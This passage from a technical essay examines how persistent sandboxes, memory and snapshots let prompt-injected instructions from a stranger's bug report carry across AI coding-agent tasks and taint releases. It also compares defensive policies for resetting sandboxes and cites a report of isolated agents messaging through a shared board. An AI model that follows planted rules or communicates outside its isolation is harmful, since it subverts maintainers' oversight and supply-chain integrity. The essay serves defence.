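Persistence still adds some risk when the credentials are the same, because different tasks offer different opportunities. An agent answering a quiz question has no reason to create a calendar event, so an attacker who wants an invitation has to wait until the user asks for one. By then there may also be new information to steal.

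The results from Huang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much waiting helps an attacker. On Claude Code, the planted rule leaked information in the session that introduced it in an average of 32% of trials. Multiplying the chance that the agent saved the rule by the chance that a saved rule later worked gives about 55% for a later session (0.67 × 0.82). On OpenClaw, the rule leaked information in 61% of the first sessions, and the same multiplication gives about 41% for a later one. Waiting therefore helped only on Claude Code, but an attacker who plants a lasting rule can try in both the first session and later ones.

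The lab's case is closer to CI, because the maintainer supplies the publishing key only on Thursday. A company agent that takes requests from many employees in one sandbox is also closer to CI, because a contractor's request and a finance manager's request would have different authority, as jobs from different repositories do on a shared runner.

With an agent, an attacker also may not need to steal the credential. An attacker on a runner normally copies a token and sends it elsewhere, which network restrictions may block. In the lab's example, the key stays in the sandbox, and the agent uses it as the maintainer intended, on a release that now contains the stranger's package. Blocking connections to unfamiliar servers wouldn't prevent that, since the release has to go to the usual place.

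### What outlives the sandbox

Destroying a sandbox removes what is inside it, but agents are useful largely because their work ends up outside it. They push code to branches, update tickets and save memories to an outside service. Each of these can carry text to the next task, just as a shared cache can carry files between fresh CI machines.

| What could carry the stranger's instructions from Monday to Thursday | Would destroying the sandbox on Monday remove it? |
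|---|---|
| An altered compiler or a hidden program in the sandbox | Yes |
| A notes file that exists only in the sandbox | Yes |
| The same notes file, after the agent has pushed it to a branch that the release uses | No |
| An entry in a memory service outside the sandbox | No |
| A comment that the agent wrote on a ticket | No |
| The stranger's original issue | No |

If the agent reads recent issues on Thursday to write the release notes, it will read the stranger's instructions again, even if Monday's task left nothing behind. This time it will be in a new sandbox that also has the publishing key. CI runners have no close equivalent, because a release job doesn't normally run code from an old, unmerged pull request.

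The branch is easier to check than the other places because a maintainer can review the change before merging it. But the maintainer may miss a dangerous sentence in a notes file if it looks like just another line about packages. Memory services can be harder to review, particularly if they rewrite or summarise what they store.

The experiments differ in what they kept between tasks. Xie and colleagues kept the sandbox and deleted the conversation, so a new sandbox for each task would have stopped the attacks that relied on files in the old one. Yang and colleagues started a new conversation for each task and kept only one memory system across all of them. Replacing the machine for each task would not have helped unless the owner had also cleared the memory.

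*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) recommends that sandboxes for sensitive tasks restrict every lasting channel that crosses the boundary, including memory and shared files, because separating conversations doesn't close these channels. The paper doesn't measure how well this works or how much usefulness is lost. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* needed isolation this thorough to keep its tests independent. It started each run from the same clean copy and made sure that no memory, skill, user profile, cache or log from one run was visible to any other.

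Separate sandboxes may not keep agents apart while they are running either. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages through a shared board. Co-investigator Greenblatt (2026) summarises the finding in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

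## When should an agent's sandbox be destroyed?

GitHub already applies its advice about CI runners to Copilot cloud agent, an AI agent that takes a task, such as fixing a reported bug, works on it in the background and opens a draft pull request. The agent's sessions can run as jobs in GitHub Actions, and a reused runner can carry leftovers from one session to the next, as it can between ordinary jobs.

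### Copilot's runners

Each Copilot task on Actions starts on a new GitHub-hosted Linux machine by default. In a guide for companies preparing to enable the agent, GitHub recommends its own machines because they are fresh each time. For companies that host their own runners, it recommends ephemeral ones.

Companies have had that second option since October 2025, when GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports self-hosted runners* announced support for runners managed by ARC. GitHub's *About customizing Copilot cloud agent's development environment* advises owners to use the agent only with single-use runners. The owner still has to clean the machine, as with ordinary CI jobs.

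Moving the agent to a self-hosted runner also removes the protection of GitHub's built-in firewall, which normally limits the agent's internet access so that planted instructions can't easily make it send code or secrets to a stranger. The firewall doesn't work on self-hosted runners, so the owner has to turn it off and write network rules to replace it. If the university lab put the agent on its own server and wrote weak rules, instructions planted in a stranger's bug report might lead the agent into the university's network.

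Until April 2026, each repository chose the agent's runner in its own setup file. GitHub's *Organization runner controls for Copilot cloud agent* announced that administrators could set a default runner for the whole organisation and lock it. The lock is initially off, and GitHub says any repository can override the default without it, so one team could send its agent to an old shared server. The lock fixes only the runner's group and label, so if the label belongs to a persistent machine, every repository's agent will be sent there.

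GitHub also expects the setup file to help a new machine become useful quickly. The file lists steps, such as installing packages, that run before the agent starts and can take up to 59 minutes. It must be on the project's main branch to work, so the setup instructions carry over from task to task and maintainers can read them. GitHub (2026) reported in April that prepared machine images had made the agent start over 20% faster.

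### What other products keep

GitHub's newer option keeps more state. In June 2026, GitHub previewed cloud sandboxes for Copilot, describing them as "fully isolated, ephemeral" (GitHub, 2026). Each session is isolated from the others but can last a long time. When the user stops a session, GitHub saves a snapshot, and resuming the session restores its files, environment variables and unfinished work. GitHub keeps the snapshot until someone deletes the session.

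In October, GitHub (2026) began letting users start a cloud session on a phone, direct it from a code editor and check it on the website. This is convenient for a long task, but it also makes it easy to give an old session a new job. In the lab's example, a maintainer who continues Monday's session on Thursday gets Monday's notes back, along with the stranger's rule about the extra package. A new cloud session would start in a sandbox without them.

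Other companies have made different choices. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, lets customers run Copilot in the cloud through its Air product. According to Thomas, in *GitHub Copilot arrive dans JetBrains Air*, each task runs in a container on a new virtual machine, with no state kept between tasks. Fly.io, which rents out cloud machines, offers persistent ones for agents, called Sprites. Willison reports that Claude Code signs in to the user's account the first time it runs on a Sprite, and that the machine is still there on later visits.

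TanStack publishes a library that connects agents to several sandbox services, and its documentation lists what each service can save. The list is second-hand evidence, and it covers what customers can do rather than what happens by default.

GitHub also has Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents inside ordinary Actions workflows and can use persistent self-hosted runners. GitHub tells workflow authors to put temporary files in a folder that the runner cleans between jobs, because files in the machine's general temporary folder can remain after a job ends.

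| Product | What stays after a task | For how long | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent on a GitHub-hosted runner | Work the agent has pushed to GitHub | Until someone deletes it; the machine lasts one session | November 2026 |
| Copilot cloud sandbox | Files, environment variables and unfinished work | Until the user deletes the session | June 2026 preview |
| Copilot on the user's own remote machine | The machine's code, tools and packages | As long as the user keeps the machine | October 2026 |
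| Agentic Workflows on a persistent runner | Files outside the folders that the runner cleans | Until the owner wipes the machine | Undated |
| JetBrains Air cloud tasks with Copilot | No state from the sandbox | One task | November 2026 |
| Fly.io Sprites | The whole disk, including installed tools | Until the user destroys it | January 2026 |
| Docker | Snapshots; the user can resume a sandbox | Depends on the user | Undated |
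| Daytona | Snapshots made after set-up; the user can resume a sandbox | Depends on the user | Undated |
| Vercel Sandbox | A persistent sandbox that the user can resume | Depends on the user | Undated |

The table covers only the sandbox, and text saved elsewhere remains even if the runner is used only once. Since June, according to GitHub's *Copilot Chat now sees your agent sessions* (2026), Copilot's chat has been able to search past agent sessions and read their logs. A maintainer who asks it how the last release went might therefore cause a model to read text from a deleted sandbox again. Copilot Memory, another preview feature, stores facts about a repository for later sessions. Agentic Workflows include jobs named "update_cache_memory" and "push_repo_memory", which suggest that some agents save their memory in the project's cache or repository.

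### The case for keeping the sandbox

Fly.io sold disposable sandboxes for years before changing its position. In January 2026, Kurt Mackey of Fly.io argued in *Code And Let Live* that they are obsolete and that agents need ordinary computers with persistent disks. He admits that he is selling something, but most of his complaints would be familiar to anyone who has used a coding agent.

First, the agent has to rebuild the project's development environment for every pull request. Mackey asks whether developers set up a new environment for each branch, and few do. But the comparison leaves out the main reason for a new environment, which is that an agent, unlike a developer, may follow instructions hidden in a bug report.

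His second complaint is that disposable sandboxes lose working state. Teams can't rely on them to keep files, so they set up storage and databases outside the sandbox, and agents write "plan files" to tell the next session what they were doing. This makes disposable sandboxes take more work to run than they appear to. It also weakens their security, because a stranger's text can still pass from task to task through outside storage that nobody reviews.

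Mackey also objects to time limits. He guesses that 99% of agent runs need less than 15 minutes, but describes a job that would have needed far longer, in which an agent built a documentation site by testing the parts of an API one by one. Jobs like this, along with long migrations and experiments, are a good reason to avoid short limits. They don't justify reusing the sandbox afterwards, because an owner can let it run for days and still destroy it when the work is finished.

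His most ambitious example is an application that never leaves its sandbox. He had Claude build a program for controlling his children's devices, and after a month it was still running on the Sprite where Claude had written it, so destroying that sandbox would destroy the application. He also likes having an agent read a running application's logs and investigate errors as users cause them. The risk is small for a family's private tool. But if strangers use the application, their input may end up in the logs, and an agent that reads the logs and can change the live program is an attractive target for prompt injection.

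Mackey says most of his colleagues don't believe his prediction that people will increasingly build and run software this way. He presents checkpoints, the Sprites term for snapshots, as a way to undo accidents such as a bad installation. He doesn't discuss an attacker who plants something in one task to affect another.

Those checkpoints are also the best answer to his complaint about rebuilding. In his demonstration, creating a Sprite took 1.0 seconds and restoring a checkpoint took about one second. These are a seller's figures for a simple machine, and he found installing a single video tool on it slow. The median set-up in *AOS-Bench* took 201 seconds. If restoring a prepared machine takes close to a second, an owner can discard what each task leaves behind and keep the installed packages.

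### Four policies for the same agent

Suppose the lab's agent does ten tasks a day. Six are bug reports from strangers, three are improvements to the lab's own code that involve no outside text, and one is a release, for which the agent receives the publishing key. Building a sandbox takes 200 seconds. Restoring a snapshot takes five seconds, assuming a larger machine than the one in Mackey's demonstration.

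| Policy | Waiting each day | What a stranger's note in the sandbox can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the sandbox | None after the first build | Every later task, including releases |
| Restore a clean snapshot after every task | 50 seconds | No later task |
| Destroy the sandbox after every task and rebuild it | 33 minutes | No later task |
| Destroy it when the inputs or credentials change, with similar tasks grouped together | 10 minutes | Other bug reports in the same group |

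Keeping the sandbox lets the agent start immediately with everything it has learned and installed. It also lets a single successful attack through a bug report influence later releases. Keeping it would be sensible if the lab's agent did only the three tasks on the lab's own code, although a malicious package could still get in and stay.

Destroying the sandbox after every task removes the note, and the 33 minutes of waiting are a smaller drawback than they sound. At GitHub's cloud sandbox prices, 200 seconds of computing with 8 gigabytes of memory costs about one cent, and a maintainer who has handed over a bug report is probably doing something else while the sandbox starts. The delay matters much more to someone working with the agent through a series of small requests.

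The lab could reduce the waiting by destroying the sandbox only when there is a change in who could have written the text the agent reads or in what its credentials allow. If it worked on its own code first, then the strangers' reports, then the release, it would build three sandboxes a day. It might safely use two, because both kinds of ordinary work could use the same limited token and the lab's code is public, so moving from its own code to strangers' reports exposes little. The resets before and after the release matter most. As on a runner that switches between outsiders' tests and trusted jobs, the first removes a stranger's note and the second removes any copy of the key.

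This saving depends on the order in which tasks arrive. If only two neighbouring tasks were alike, the lab would build nine sandboxes instead of ten and save just over three minutes.

It is also hard to know when the inputs have changed. The lab may think that a task involves only its own code, but the agent may get stuck and look for an answer on a public forum. The software that runs the agent has to record what the agent opens and treat the sandbox as exposed once that includes outside content. The agent shouldn't make that judgement itself, since a planted instruction could mislead it into trusting what it read. An agent that uses one powerful token for all its work never changes credentials, so the owner has to split that token into narrower ones first.

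Restoring a clean snapshot after every task looks best for this workload. It blocks the same route through the machine as a complete rebuild and takes less than a minute a day. Where restoring is slow, resetting when trust or authority changes is a reasonable compromise. The lab could also keep one sandbox for strangers' reports and another for its own code, stopping one and starting the other instead of destroying either. At GitHub's price of $0.005 per gigabyte a month, a stopped 20-gigabyte sandbox costs about ten cents a month. The sandbox for strangers' reports would still need regular cleaning, because one stranger's text could affect the fix for somebody else's bug.

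A task can span several requests. If fixing one bug takes four sessions over three days, the agent can keep the same sandbox throughout, since the sessions involve the same credentials and text from the same people. The lab would destroy the sandbox when the fix is merged and use another for the release.

### How a poisoned snapshot defeats a restore

Restoring a snapshot can remove what a task did, as when Mackey returns a machine to its starting point after a bad installation. It can also preserve that work, as when GitHub's cloud sandboxes let a task resume where it stopped. Much the same software may serve both purposes. How secure the restored machine is depends on what happened to it before the snapshot.

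Suppose the lab wants to keep the agent's useful notes, so it saves a new snapshot after each task and starts the next task from it. The ten daily restores then remove nothing. In a five-day week the agent reads 30 strangers' reports. If each contained planted text with a 1% chance of getting into the notes, the chance of at least one getting in would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. Later snapshots would probably include that text, so each new task would start with it.

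Snapshots can preserve credentials too. If a maintainer checkpoints a Sprite after Claude Code has signed in, the checkpoint probably contains the login. GitHub's cloud sandboxes restore environment variables, where programs often keep keys. So the lab should take its snapshot before supplying any credentials, then supply them at the start of each task.

The snapshot should also be built from a written list of steps on a new machine, never from a sandbox that has done work. The remaining danger is then a malicious package or tool that gets in while the snapshot is being prepared. Rebuilding completely for every task doesn't avoid that danger and can increase it, because each rebuild may download the newest packages. A snapshot prepared on the morning of 11 May 2026 couldn't have contained the malicious TanStack versions published that evening. A sandbox built a few minutes after they appeared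 could have installed them, unless the project specified exact versions.

A poisoned snapshot affects every task until somebody replaces it, and even a clean one misses security fixes as it ages. Preparing a new snapshot each week and keeping the last few would limit both problems. If the lab later discovered that a package had been malicious since Wednesday, it could go back to a snapshot from before then.

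A snapshot of a suspicious sandbox can also preserve evidence, as long as the owner marks it so that no task ever starts from it.

### Carrying work forward through review

Destroying a sandbox loses less work if the agent regularly saves its useful results somewhere a person checks them. When a user stops a Copilot session on Actions, GitHub ends the run but keeps any changes already pushed to the repository. A pull request can contain the fix, the list of packages, the setup steps and the agent's notes, and a new sandbox can start from whatever the maintainers merge.

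GitHub restricts this route in several ways. Copilot can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge its own pull request. A person has to review and merge the work, and by default the project's workflows don't run on it until someone with write access approves them. If the repository requires pull request approvals, the person who gave Copilot the task can't provide one.

The agent also has no access to the project's ordinary Actions secrets. If the lab stores its publishing key among them, a normal CI job can still publish the release after the merge, and the agent never needs the key. A stranger's instruction to the agent can then affect a release only if a reviewer approves the resulting change.

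GitHub screens some of what reaches the agent. Only people with write access can start a task directly, and Copilot never receives comments from anyone else. But in the lab's example, the stranger wrote the issue itself, and a maintainer assigned it to Copilot. GitHub also removes hidden text, such as HTML comments in an issue, but a visible instruction would presumably get through.

Copilot also checks new packages against a database of known malware and serious flaws. The stranger's package might be too new to be listed there, so the reviewer has to notice when a simple bug fix adds a package or changes the agent's notes. GitHub recommends that companies require a specific team's approval for changes to the files that configure Copilot. The lab should do the same for its notes file, because once someone merges a bad line, every new sandbox will start with it.

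Work can also move between sessions before anyone has reviewed it. If somebody mentions Copilot on one of its open pull requests, the new session can push to the same branch, and it would work from the files already there. A rule that the first session wrote into the notes could then influence the second, even though the second runs on a new machine and nothing has been merged. This is acceptable if both sessions have the same limited access. The lab should not give an agent the publishing key while it is working from an unreviewed branch.

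Agentic Workflows apply a similar separation within one workflow. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the agent has read-only access by default and that separate jobs with their own limited permissions make any changes. An agent that reads a stranger's issue therefore doesn't hold the token needed to make changes. Project authors can undo this by giving the agent write permission directly or by adding custom jobs, which the protections don't cover. Even without those changes, the job that writes acts on text from an agent that may have followed a stranger's instructions, so it should accept only the kinds of change the workflow needs, such as adding a label or opening a draft pull request.
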